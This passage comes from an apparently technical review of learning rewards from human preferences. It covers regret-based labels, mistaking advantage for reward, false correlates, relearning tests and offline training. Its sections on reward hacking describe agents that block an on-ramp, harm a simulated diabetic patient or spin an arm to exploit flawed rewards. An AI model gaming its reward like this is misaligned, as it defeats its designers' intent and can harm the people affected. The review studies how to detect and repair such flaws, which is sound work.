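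### Three ways in which partial-return labels fail

Labels based on the partial return do not have this guarantee. Knox and colleagues find three situations in which such labels are not enough to determine the best behaviour.

In one example, an agent can play safe and receive 0, or take a gamble that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 the other half. The gamble averages +0.5 if the prize is 11, so the agent should take it, and −0.5 if the prize is 9, so the agent should refuse. A clip can show a win, a loss or the safe choice, and with either prize an oracle that compares clips by reward ranks the win first, the safe choice second and the loss last.

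| Prize | Best action | Ranking by partial return | Ranking by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Take the risk | Win, then safe choice, then loss | Win and loss tie for first, then safe choice |
| 9 | Play safe | Win, then safe choice, then loss | Safe choice first, then win and loss tie |

Each clip of the gamble shows only one result, and the oracle judges that result. A regret-based teacher judges the decision to gamble regardless of the result, so when the prize is 11, it prefers even a losing gamble to the safe choice.

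This failure occurs only if the teacher never makes mistakes. A teacher that follows the Bradley-Terry formula occasionally prefers the safe clip to the winning one, about once in 60,000 comparisons when the prize is 11 and once in 8,100 when it is 9. Unlimited data would reveal these frequencies, and therefore the size of the prize. Knox and colleagues explain this with utility theory. Error-free choices between outcomes show only their order, but decisions about risk also require knowing how much better one outcome is than another. An oracle teacher never errs, so its labels give only the order.

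Labels based on reward can fail to identify the best policy even when the environment is deterministic. Suppose an agent can leave a room through an exit with a reward of −2 or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each step has a reward of −0.5, for a total of −1, but worse if each has a reward of −1.5, for a total of −3. When every segment is one step long, an error-free oracle that compares rewards prefers a detour step to the exit in both cases, so its labels can't be used to tell which route is better. Longer segments would solve this example, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar task for any fixed segment length.

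Partial-return labels can also fail when episodes vary in length, because they do not determine the zero point of the reward, whether or not the teacher makes random mistakes. In the grid example, a learner that recovers the right reward plus 2 per step would have the agent stay away from the goal instead of hurrying to it. Regret labels rule out this shift, because entering the goal would be a mistake under the shifted reward. Knox and colleagues report that partial-return learning performed catastrophically badly in their grid worlds with variable episode lengths until they added a workaround.

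The remaining case is segments of a single step, the usual length in language-model training, where a person compares two replies to a prompt. The partial return of such a segment is its immediate reward, so the labels don't depend on the discount factor. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, and another gives nothing now but 2 on the next step. The second action is worth 1.8 with a discount factor of 0.9, which makes it the better choice, but only 0.8 with a factor of 0.4, which makes it the worse one. Partial-return labels are identical in both cases, so even a learner that recovers the reward exactly has to get the discount factor from somewhere else. A regret-based teacher takes the later reward into account when it judges the first step, so its labels differ between the two cases.

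Regret labels also did better with limited data. Knox and colleagues generated 100 random grid worlds in which a vehicle has to reach a destination, and drew segments of three random actions. In each world, one teacher labelled pairs of segments by partial return and another labelled the same pairs by regret, and each learner assumed the rule its teacher followed. They then graded the learned policies by the environment reward, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour, 1 is optimal and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal. The regret labels led to near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size, with or without random mistakes in the labels, and the difference in returns was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in 86 per cent of the comparisons. Because both learners assumed the correct rule for their teacher, this shows that regret labels carry more usable information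 about these tasks. It doesn't show that people produce such labels, though Knox and colleagues also found that regret predicted the choices of human subjects better than partial return did.

Learning from regret labels takes more computation. To predict the next label, the learner needs the optimal values, which change each time it updates its estimate of the reward. Knox and colleagues approximated these values from a set of policies computed in advance, so they did not have to solve the task again at every update. Their version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it still runs more slowly than partial-return learning.

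### Mistaking advantage for reward

Nearly every algorithm assumes that people judge by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why these algorithms can work even if people judge by regret. The usual learner looks for a function that gives each step a number, such that the sums over segments explain the labels. That function is the reward if the labels come from partial returns, and the optimal advantage if they come from regret, because a segment's negated regret is the sum of the optimal advantages of its steps. With regret labels, the same program therefore learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which the experimenter then gives to a reinforcement learning algorithm as if it were a reward.

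Suppose the approximation is perfect. In every state, the best action now earns a reward of exactly 0 and all others earn less. An agent can never do better than 0 in total, and it can achieve 0 by always choosing a best action. The optimal value of every state under the new reward is therefore 0, which leaves

$$Q^*_{\text{new}}(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma \cdot 0 = A^*(s,a)$$

The best action under the new reward is the one with the highest advantage, which is also the best action under the original reward, so the mistake preserves the optimal policies. It also makes the discount factor irrelevant, which resolves the problem with one-step segments.

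The optimal advantage is easier to learn from than the reward it is derived from. In the grid example, the environment reward is −1 for a step in either direction, so an agent can learn which way to go only by reaching the goal and tracing the benefit back through many steps. The advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, so the immediate reward shows whether the step was a mistake. This is a very strong form of reward shaping. The usual way to shape a reward without changing the optimal policies is to add the change in some measure of how promising each state is. If that measure is the optimal value, the shaped reward for a step is $r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, where $s'$ is the next state. On average this equals the optimal advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. A learned reward can therefore train an agent faster than the environment reward does, even if it represents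 the task no better. This may partly explain why some of Christiano and colleagues' agents did better on the learned reward. However, the derivation applies only to labels based on regret, and an oracle teacher's labels are based on partial return.

### When the learned advantage is only approximate

The most damaging errors in a learned advantage occur when the best action in some state does not score exactly 0. Suppose the learner scores the best action in each of a few neighbouring states at +0.1. An agent without discounting can loop through those states and collect reward forever, so it will never finish the task. If every loop instead has a negative total reward, the agent does better to end the episode at some point, even in a bad way, because its total would otherwise fall without limit. The labels do little to prevent either error because they do not determine the zero point.

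An agent can avoid the problem by choosing the action with the highest learned score in each state, without further reinforcement learning. Adding a constant to the scores does not change that choice. Knox and colleagues used this to test their explanation. They reasoned that the agent's tendency to avoid or seek the end of an episode should depend on the largest total that the learned function gives to any loop, meaning a segment that begins and ends in the same state. If that total is positive, an agent that treats the function as a reward will avoid ending the episode, and if it is negative, the agent will try to end it. This bias should help when the right behaviour has the same tendency and hurt when it has the opposite one.

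Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 trials on 90 small grid worlds, with 10, 100 or 1,000 regret labels, segments of one or two steps, and labels with or without random mistakes. In 1,005 trials, treating the learned function as a reward produced the same performance as using it directly. Of the 75 trials with a difference, 73 went in the predicted direction, and in the other two both methods were close to optimal. These 75 trials still matter because they could not say what makes the loop total positive or negative in a particular case, so a designer cannot know in advance which bias the learned reward will have.

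One fix is to shift the scores so that the best action in every state gets exactly 0. This removed all differences between the two methods in the 90 grid worlds, but Knox and colleagues advise against it because it could change the optimal policy if the teacher was judging by partial return. They suggest instead extending segments past the end of an episode with steps that stay in the final state and give no reward. Comparisons with these steps give the learner a fixed reference point for zero. In 30 grid worlds, this moved the highest score in each state closer to 0 at every dataset size, though not all the way.

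They also tested the shaping effect with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values by trial and error. They fitted the advantage to 100,000 error-free regret labels and ran the algorithm in 100 grid worlds. It learned faster with the fitted advantage as its reward than with the environment reward, and faster still with the exact advantage. The labels were unusually plentiful and came from a teacher that knew the optimal solution, so the test shows what shaping can do under good conditions. The speedup also matters less because an agent with the fitted advantage could skip Q-learning and pick the highest-scoring action.

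The same reasoning changes how to interpret the training of language models. Developers usually fit a score to comparisons between replies and then treat each reply as a complete task, with a discount factor of 0, even when it is one turn in a long conversation. Under the partial-return interpretation, this ignores the reply's effects on the rest of the conversation. If the people who compared the replies took those effects into account, the fitted score is an advantage that already includes them, and choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. Hejna and colleagues show that the two interpretations coincide when the conversation consists of one reply to a given prompt, because both replies start in the same state and nothing follows them.

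### People who do not judge by regret

Regret labels require a teacher who can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes less plausible as people's expertise falls. Most people can see that a car should not head for a wall, but few can say which of two reasonable chess moves falls further short of the best move. A person with a mistaken idea of good play could still give perfectly consistent labels, and the learner would at best recover the policy that this person believes is optimal.

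People may also judge outcomes instead of decisions. Somebody who watches a clip of a winning lottery ticket may prefer it to a clip of money left in the bank, although buying the ticket was a poor decision. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat this as a separate preference model, which they call change in expected return:

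$$\Delta(\sigma) = \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_k) - V^*(s_0)$$

In a deterministic environment, the change in expected return equals the negated regret, but the two can disagree when chance is involved. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that can enter a tunnel and come out of a random exit, one of which has a sheep on it. Hitting the sheep ends the episode with a loss of 50. Entering the tunnel can be a bad decision and still lead to the best outcome. In that case, the change in expected return favours the vehicle that entered and avoided the sheep, while regret favours one that stayed out.

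The difference affects what we can learn from the labels. In the gamble with a prize of 11, the starting state is worth 0.5, so the change in expected return is 10.5 for a win, −0.5 for the safe choice and −10.5 for a loss. This is the same order as for partial return, and it does not change with a prize of 9. Labels from a person who looks ahead but judges outcomes would therefore determine the right decision no better than an oracle's labels do. The human data that Knox and colleagues collected in 2022 come from a deterministic task, so we cannot use them to tell the two kinds of judgement apart.

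Even an expert's regret-based labels may mislead an imperfect agent, because regret values each step on the assumption that the agent will play perfectly afterwards. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, so a regret-based teacher prefers it, but an imperfect driver who learns from that label may go over the edge. Dandekar and colleagues propose replacing the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy that the labeller believes the agent will follow. In their human study, watching a video of a car driving safely or dangerously affected which clips people later preferred, so people may already judge partly by how they expect the agent to act.

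Suppose a labeller's estimates of action values differ by at most $\delta$ from the estimates that would lead to the best trained policy. The proof shows that the agent's expected return then falls short of the best achievable return by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, this limit is $100\delta$, which is loose enough to allow serious losses. The proof assumes error-free labels, one-step segments, and a policy that stores a separate choice for each state.

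To measure the effect of the mismatch, Dandekar and colleagues trained agents in a grid world with cliffs. The agents sometimes acted at random, and the simulated labellers held different beliefs about how often this happened. The table shows the average returns for two kinds of labeller.

| How often the agent acts at random | Labeller assumes a perfect agent | Labeller knows the true rate |
|---|---|---|
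| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

The labeller who assumed perfection did worse with the clumsier agents, which learned to walk too close to the cliff. But the losses were modest, and at 10 per cent the labeller with the mistaken belief produced the better agent, so the results support the theory less strongly than the cliff-road story suggests. Dandekar and colleagues also agree with Knox and colleagues that the labeller should assume optimal play if the labels are unlimited and error-free and the agent can carry out any policy.

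### Tests with neural networks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from grid worlds small enough for a program to compute the optimal values exactly. Larger tasks need neural networks, and the learner then has to approximate those values while its estimate of the reward keeps changing. Hejna and colleagues found a way round this. They use a form of reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for keeping its behaviour varied as well as for its return. In that setting, the optimal advantage and the optimal policy $\pi^*$ contain the same information:

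$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the weight given to variety. Contrastive Preference Learning replaces each advantage in the regret model with the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the action. Training then adjusts the policy directly to make the observed preferences likely, without a reward model or a value function. The added constant is no longer a problem because the probabilities of all actions must sum to 1. With unlimited regret labels, the method provably recovers the optimal policy.

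To test the method on six robot-arm tasks, they trained policies to a success rate of about 50 per cent, cut recordings of the policies' behaviour into 64-step segments and labelled the segments by estimated regret. One rival method learned a reward under the partial-return assumption and then trained a policy on it, so it mistook advantage for reward, the error Knox and colleagues had analysed. With 10,000 comparisons and direct access to the robot's state, the new method beat the earlier ones on five of the six tasks. When the agent had to work from images, the new method and this rival performed about equally on most tasks, although the new one needed less than a quarter of the parameters and trained about 1.6 times as fast. Mistaking advantage for reward therefore hurt performance on some tasks and did little harm on others, much as in the grid worlds. Every method received the same regret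 labels, so the comparison cannot show whether partial-return labels would have been less informative.

Later methods have used the regret model. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on Contrastive Preference Learning to train policies from recorded data under safety constraints. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few labelled examples. In one version of the method, the teacher compares two actions in the same state and samples its choice from the Bradley-Terry formula applied to their optimal advantages. In the other, it compares whole trajectories by total reward.

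One of Dong and colleagues' test tasks is a 10-by-10 grid where the reward is 1 at a hidden goal and 0 everywhere else, and a formula gives the optimal advantages. For a Meta-World task in which a robot arm reaches for a target, they estimated the optimal advantages from a fully trained agent, as Hejna and colleagues had done. On the robot task, the method that learned from step-by-step labels did better than a baseline that saw the true rewards and the optimal actions during training. The methods that learned from whole-trajectory labels were less competitive.

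The contrast doesn't isolate the effect of regret, because the two teachers differ in both how they score behavior and how often they give feedback. It also depends on a teacher that few people could match. In the hidden-goal grid, comparing two single steps by their immediate reward would nearly always produce a tie, so the useful information in the labels comes from the teacher's knowledge of where the goal is.

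## Simulation experiments: training on the learned reward or on the environment reward

An experimenter can measure the performance lost to a learned reward by training two agents on the same task, one on the learned reward and the other on the environment reward, and scoring both with the environment reward. The environment reward nearly always produces the labels too, so any shortfall in the agent trained on the learned reward must arise between the labels and the policy. There may be too few labels, the reward model may generalise badly from them, or the policy may exploit the model's mistakes.

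### Near matches on robots, mixed results on Atari

Christiano and colleagues made this comparison on eight control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained agents with 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from an oracle teacher, five times at each setting, and trained others directly on the environment reward. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched the directly trained ones on average on all eight tasks, though their training was less stable and their results varied more between runs. With 1,400 labels, they did slightly better than the agents trained on the environment reward.

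Christiano and colleagues suggest that shaping was responsible, because the learned reward gave positive scores to any behaviour usually followed by high reward. This remains a conjecture for oracle labels. The tasks also suited the method, because every environment reward was an at most quadratic function of distances, positions and velocities, which a neural network can approximate easily.

On seven Atari games, the reward model worked from screen images. The paper gives conflicting label counts for these runs, from 350 up to 5,500. With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert they learned more slowly but eventually came near its level. On Space Invaders and Breakout they never caught up, though they improved a lot and often cleared the first level of Space Invaders. On Enduro, the agent trained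 directly on the environment reward struggled too, because random exploration rarely leads to passing another car, so matching its score would be weak evidence that the learned reward works.

Christiano and colleagues then changed one part of their method at a time. The most relevant change here was collecting all the labels at the start, which led to the endless Pong rallies mentioned earlier.

In another variant, the teacher reported the total environment reward of each segment instead of saying which segment was better, and the reward model learned to predict that total. The totals give more information than the comparisons, which can be worked out from them. Even so, training on totals worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards vary so much in size that they are hard to predict. On Atari, where the experimenters reduced each reward to little more than its sign,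 neither kind of label was consistently better. Cutting the robot segments to a single step also hurt performance, and agents would have needed many more comparisons to make up for it.

### Normalised return as a yardstick

Normalised return makes results comparable across tasks, and a value of 1 means that learning the reward caused no loss in performance. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a method of the same name, reports this measure for four preference-based algorithms on three locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with between 100 and 4,000 oracle labels per task.

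| Method | Locomotion | Robot arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.704 | 0.358 | 0.531 |
| SURF | 0.550 | 0.309 | 0.430 |
| MRN, which tunes the reward model to improve value estimates | 0.781 | 0.614 | 0.698 |
| STAR | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.941 |

With so few labels, most methods scored much lower when trained on the learned reward than on the environment reward. SURF, which adds pseudo-labels to PEBBLE, scored below PEBBLE here, although Park and colleagues found the opposite in their own tests.

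A score of 1.000 on this measure means only that the agent equalled the baseline, which may itself have failed often. In a separate ablation experiment, Bai and colleagues' complete method succeeded in 65 per cent of attempts at opening a window and 81 per cent of attempts at sweeping an object into a hole.

Dividing one return by another also treats zero as the return of an agent that has learned nothing. Suppose an untrained agent earns 500, the preference-trained agent 600 and the baseline 1,000. The ratio is 0.6, but the preference-trained agent has achieved only a fifth of the baseline's improvement over the untrained agent. Shin and colleagues avoid this by scoring a random policy 0 and an agent trained on the true rewards 100. Other papers set zero differently, so a normalised return of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in two papers.

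### High accuracy on preferences and poor behaviour

A reward model that predicts the teacher's choices well can still fail to train a good agent. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found this on three tasks: the arm task Reacher; Feeding, in which a robot brings a spoon of food to a patient's mouth; and Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

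They trained an expert on the environment reward and added different amounts of noise to its behaviour to produce trajectories of varying quality. They then used the environment reward to label 52,326 pairs of these trajectories, fitted a reward model to the labels, and trained a new policy on that model for a million steps. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Task | Correct predictions on unseen pairs | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on environment reward | Learned reward's total for its own policy | Learned reward's total for the other policy |
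|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the learned reward gave the unsuccessful policy a higher total than the successful one on every task. If reinforcement learning had failed to maximise the learned reward, the successful policy would have had the higher total, so the training worked and the learned reward was wrong.

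Reacher also shows why the simple ratio is misleading when returns are negative. The environment return was −42.7 for the policy trained on the learned reward and −5.6 for the one trained on the environment reward. Dividing the first by the second gives a normalised return of about 7.7, which wrongly suggests that the policy trained on the learned reward did much better.

The reward models had learned false correlates, features that accompany good behaviour in the training data but don't make it good. Nearly all the feeding trajectories approach the mouth from in front of the face, so the model could use the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. Suppose the spoon's position $d$ is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it, and the true reward is $-|d|$. As long as $d$ stays positive, a learned reward of $-d$ ranks every pair correctly. But a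 spoon 3 units behind the mouth gets −3 from the true reward and +3 from the learned one, which is more than the 0 that either gives a spoon at the mouth. The trained robot did move the spoon towards the back of the head.

In Reacher, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds in the training data, and the model gave speed a small positive weight. The agent could increase its speed far beyond the range in the data, so even a small weight produced a large reward. The agent folded its arm and spun. The model had correctly scored an arm that folded without spinning below one that reached the target, but it scored the spinning arm above both.

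*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion and relates it to a known failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always to the right and agents can learn to run right rather than to get the coin. CoinRun agents train on the correct reward, so a policy trained on the environment reward can also rely on false correlates. But a flawed learned reward, unlike the environment reward, keeps rewarding the wrong behaviour however long the agent trains.

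The error cannot be detected from accuracy on held-out pairs if those pairs come from the same kind of recording. Tien and colleagues used 1,770 test pairs, the number that their 60 test trajectories can form. Similarly, 324 trajectories can form 52,326 pairs, so a large number of comparisons need not cover a wide range of behaviour. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, higher accuracy on held-out pairs sometimes went with worse policies.

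Attempted remedies had limited success. In Reacher, removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, improved performance almost in proportion to the number removed. This did not help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the distance between spoon and mouth, which the model needs. A larger reward model did not reliably help. A penalty for straying from the training data made performance worse because the agent learned to exploit the penalty as well. In Itch Scratching, more data and cleaner inputs both failed, and performance rose sharply only when the model received an extra input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully.

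In one experiment, they hid the food from the learner in Feeding. A policy trained on the environment reward still succeeded 99 per cent of the time, because the simulator computed that reward from the full state, so the reward indirectly revealed when food had spilled. A policy trained on a learned reward without that input brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4 per cent of the time. With full information, the policy trained on the learned reward reached 97 per cent. A gap between the two agents can therefore come from information missing from the reward model's input, even if the labels are perfect.

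The contrast with Christiano and colleagues' robots probably comes largely from when the labels were collected. Tien and colleagues fitted the reward once, before the policy started to train. In the usual loop, a spinning arm would soon appear in the pairs, and the oracle would rate it lower. This explanation fits the poor results that Christiano and colleagues got when they collected all their labels early. Tien and colleagues also suggest that repeated labelling would probably help, but they explored it only briefly.

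### Training a second agent on the finished reward

Labelling throughout training keeps the original agent learning the intended behaviour, but the final learned reward may still be poor. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) checked this with a relearning test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They ran the ordinary training loop, froze the learned reward, trained a new agent on it from random initial parameters, and scored both agents with the environment reward.

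Training a new agent on the learned reward is closer to how the baseline agent is trained, because the baseline also starts from scratch and receives the same reward throughout. The original agent receives a reward that is repeatedly corrected for its latest behaviour, and a reward that helped that agent may not teach the task to another. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method that works only for the original agent learns a policy and uses the reward as a training aid. That can be enough for someone who only wants the policy, but not for someone who wants to train a stronger agent on the same reward later.

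One experiment used HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and varied how long the agent trained between rounds of labelling. Total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, with the same number of comparisons throughout. Each setting had ten learned rewards, with five new agents trained on each. With more training between rounds, the original agents did better and the new agents did worse.

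McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the labelled data explain this result. With 1 million steps, the segments covered the whole range from poor to good running. With 8 million, the agent had become good early, and the segments clustered where the environment reward was high. Almost no comparisons showed the transition from bad running to good, so the reward model had little data for scoring the stage where a new agent starts. In small tasks with a limited number of states, they did not see the same increase in failures with longer training.

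A false correlate can lead a reward model to learn a wrong rule that fits all its data, while narrow coverage can leave it with no rule for some situations, so its output there depends on chance details of training. A second experiment isolates the effect of narrow coverage. An agent gets reward for staying in one of two rooms and soon learns to stay there, so the data contain little from the other room. A reward model can then give some unvisited place a spuriously high score. New agents trained on a single reward model performed erratically. Some did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

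Averaging five reward models fixed this, and all the new agents did at least as well as the originals. Models that start from different random parameters tend to make errors in different places. If one model scores an unvisited square 5 and the other four score it 0, the average is 1, which may be lower than the reward for staying in the right room. Averaging made almost no difference to the original agents, so an experimenter who graded only those would have missed its benefit.

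HalfCheetah's reward is nearly linear in the agent's observations. McKinney and colleagues caution that the remedies from their small experiments may not carry over to larger tasks.

### Similarity to the environment reward

An experimenter might hope to skip the second agent and simply check how closely the learned reward follows the environment reward. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested this while comparing six kinds of simulated feedback. All six came from the environment reward or from expert agents trained on it:

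- ratings from 1 to 10 of a segment's discounted return
- comparisons of two segments, leaving out pairs with nearly equal returns
- demonstrations by an expert, which the learner treats as better than random behaviour
- corrections, in which an expert starts from the same state as a segment and does better
- descriptions, which give the average reward of a group of similar states and actions
- comparisons between two such groups

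For each of ten tasks, a reward model was fitted to 10,000 pieces of feedback, and agents then trained on it without further labels. The feedback covered recordings from 20 stages in the training of four expert agents, so the behavior ranged from clumsy to skilled. In three environments, some feedback types produced agents as good as the expert. In others, including the swimming robot Swimmer and the four-legged Ant, agents trained with any of the feedback types performed well below those trained on the environment reward.

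Descriptions and comparisons between groups generally did best, though demonstrations did best in Swimmer. The advantage of descriptions is hard to transfer to real use, because a program that reports the average reward of a group of states gives the learner a coarse version of the environment reward. A person who could do that reliably would have little need for a learned reward.

Metz and colleagues then measured the correlation between each learned reward and the environment reward on separate recordings. This correlation was a poor predictor of the agents' returns. In Ant, the learned rewards correlated highly with the environment reward, but the agents did badly. In Humanoid, a two-legged robot, the correlation was lower, especially for rewards learned from demonstrations, but the agents performed almost as well as the expert.

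The earlier experiments plausibly explain both parts of this result. A correlation measures agreement on recorded behaviour, but an agent that maximises the learned reward moves to wherever that reward is highest, which may be outside the recordings. Conversely, a reward can have the wrong values almost everywhere and still lead to good behaviour if it gives the best behaviour the highest total, as a correctly shaped reward does.

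### Errors that grow while the policy trains

Many algorithms train a policy by estimating the value of each action, the return expected to follow it. They update an estimate using the highest estimate for the next state. If three actions in that state are each worth 10 but are estimated at 9, 10 and 12, the algorithm uses 12, overvalues the state by 2 and passes the error back to earlier states. If the learned reward is also too high for some actions, taking the highest estimate favors those actions in the same way.

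Bai and colleagues measured overestimation on a running task by averaging the value estimates over 10,000 states and comparing them with the environment return the policy then earned. SURF overestimated by 32 per cent, MRN by 25 per cent and STAR by 7 per cent. Because the estimates come from the learned reward and the return from the environment reward, these percentages combine errors in the learned reward with errors in the value estimates.

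STAR makes two changes. The first limits the reward gap between two segments, which error-free labels would otherwise widen without end. STAR moves a small part $\varepsilon$ of the label's weight to the rejected segment, and the loss is then lowest at

$$\hat R(A) - \hat R(B) = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the gap settles at about 4.6, and with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ at about 2.2. A larger $\varepsilon$ worked best on tasks with few labels, which is consistent with models overfitting more when they have little data. The second change keeps the policy close to a cautious estimate of value that uses only actions in the agent's stored experience.

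On the running task, the complete method achieved a return of 713.5. The return was 609.2 without the limit on the gap, 579.7 without the cautious estimate, and 491.5 without either. Every version used the same labels, so how the algorithm handles a flawed reward can matter as much as the number of labels.

### Repairing a reward that somebody wrote

So far, the learned reward has started from nothing. In many applications someone can write down a rough reward, even if an agent would exploit it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps such a reward and uses preferences to learn a correction:

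$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Here $s'$ is the state after the action, and $g$ is a neural network. The experiments use three reward functions: a hand-written reward with a known flaw, a corrected reward for training the agent, and the environment reward for labeling the trajectories and evaluating the result.

Agents exploit the hand-written rewards in all four test tasks. In a traffic simulation, the reward is the average speed, and the agent raises it by using its cars to block an on-ramp so that other vehicles cannot join the motorway. In a pandemic simulation, the reward leaves out the political damage lockdowns cause, and the agent keeps strict rules in place when infections are low. An agent that gives insulin to a simulated diabetic saves money in ways that harm the patient's health. In a small grid world, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can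 instead visit a sprinkler square that makes them all look watered.

In each round, the teacher compares trajectories from the current agent with trajectories from a reference policy, which is safe but not very good. When a label contradicts the hand-written reward, the correction could raise the preferred trajectory's score or lower the other's. The method favours lowering, because hand-written rewards usually fail by rewarding undesirable behaviour too much. When the label and the hand-written reward agree, the method keeps the correction close to zero.

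The results use a scale on which the reference policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the environment reward scores 1. Over three runs per task, agents trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference policy on all four tasks and matched or beat every rival method with the same number of labels. Rival methods that learned a reward from scratch usually needed more preferences. Cao and colleagues' method, which also adds a learned term to a rough reward but has no reference policy to compare with, did not recover from the flawed rewards even with many labels.

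Several competing methods were also unstable. Their agents improved and then got worse as labels accumulated, because a small change in a reward can cause a large change in the best policy. An experimenter can see this decline in the environment reward and keep an earlier agent. Someone training an agent for a task without a reward function could not see it and might stop when the agent is performing badly. Reporting the normalised return from the best point in training therefore makes a method look better than it would be in use.

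In a relearning test, the repaired rewards trained new agents reliably from different random starts, and longer training did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, performance eventually fell with longer training, so the repaired reward still had errors that an agent could exploit. The paper proves that, in the limit, the final agent does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes unlimited, error-free labels based on regret, while the experiments used randomly sampled labels based on the total reward of whole trajectories.

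### Offline training and rewards that hardly matter

Offline training should make the comparison between learned and environment rewards cleaner, since both agents learn from the same fixed recordings and only the reward at each step differs. *Binary Reward Labeling* uses a very simple learned reward, giving +1 to every step of a preferred segment and −1 to every step of a rejected one, and then runs a standard offline algorithm on the labeled data.

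This shortcut has some justification. The loss on a pair falls as the preferred sum of rewards rises further above the rejected one. If no combination of state and action repeats in the data, each pair can be fitted separately, so the rewards that fit the labels best are the largest possible for all preferred steps and the smallest possible for all rejected ones. This holds for any rule under which a larger gap in reward makes the preference more likely, so the learner does not need to know which such rule the teacher follows.

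The experiments used 20-step segments from recordings of three simulated robots. A simulated teacher labeled preferences between segments by sampling from the Bradley-Terry formula. For comparison, other agents trained on the same states and actions, some with the true rewards and others with the output of an ordinary reward model. The "medium" recordings come from a half-trained agent, "medium-replay" from everything such an agent did while learning, and "medium-expert" from a mixture of half-trained and expert agents.

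| Recordings | True rewards | Binary labels | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 98.1 | 75.9 | 56.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 62.6 | 61.7 | 57.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 87.1 | 92.2 | 87.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 57.2 | 36.4 | 43.4 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 94.1 | 28.5 | 24.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 97.7 | 97.6 | 74.9 |
| Walker2d, medium | 80.8 | 49.7 | 58.6 |
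| Walker2d, medium-replay | 75.4 | 34.9 | 13.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 111.7 | 109.9 | 90.1 |

Training with the binary labels nearly matched or beat training with the true rewards on all three medium-expert sets, but it scored less than half as high on the replay data for Hopper and Walker2d. The medium-expert results may mean that the reward hardly mattered on those recordings, rather than that preferences are almost as good as the true reward when the data include expert behaviour.

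Shin and colleagues tried constant and zero rewards, and their results show how little the choice of reward can matter. On expert Hopper data, training on the true rewards gave a return of 571.7, and training on the constant reward gave 617.2. On medium HalfCheetah data, the returns were 4,096 with the true rewards and 3,984 with the constant reward, and on medium-expert Hopper data they were 623 and 616.

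The algorithm copies the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out better than average. If every reward is zero, no action turns out better than another, so all get equal weight and the agent imitates the data. Imitation was not enough where the recordings were random or served many purposes. In a maze whose recordings show an agent travelling between random points, the agent scored 134.6 when trained on the true reward, 30.5 on the constant reward and 34.5 on zeros.

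Imitation alone does not explain how well agents can do when trained on a false reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) trained agents with the true reward replaced by zeros, by random numbers or by its negative. On many Hopper datasets, these agents did much better than an imitator and better than the policy that had produced the data. Some beat agents trained on the true reward. The agents trained on false rewards also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of those rewards encouraged it. The effect appeared with five offline algorithms and on dozens of datasets.

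Offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assume that unfamiliar situations are bad, because the agent cannot test actions that are missing from its data. Suppose every recorded step has a reward of 0, the algorithm assigns −1 to every step outside the data, and the discount factor is 0.99. A path that leaves the data after 50 steps and never returns has a discounted return of about −60, while one that leaves after 500 steps has a return of about −0.7. The agent therefore learns to stay within the recorded behaviour as long as it can, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct.

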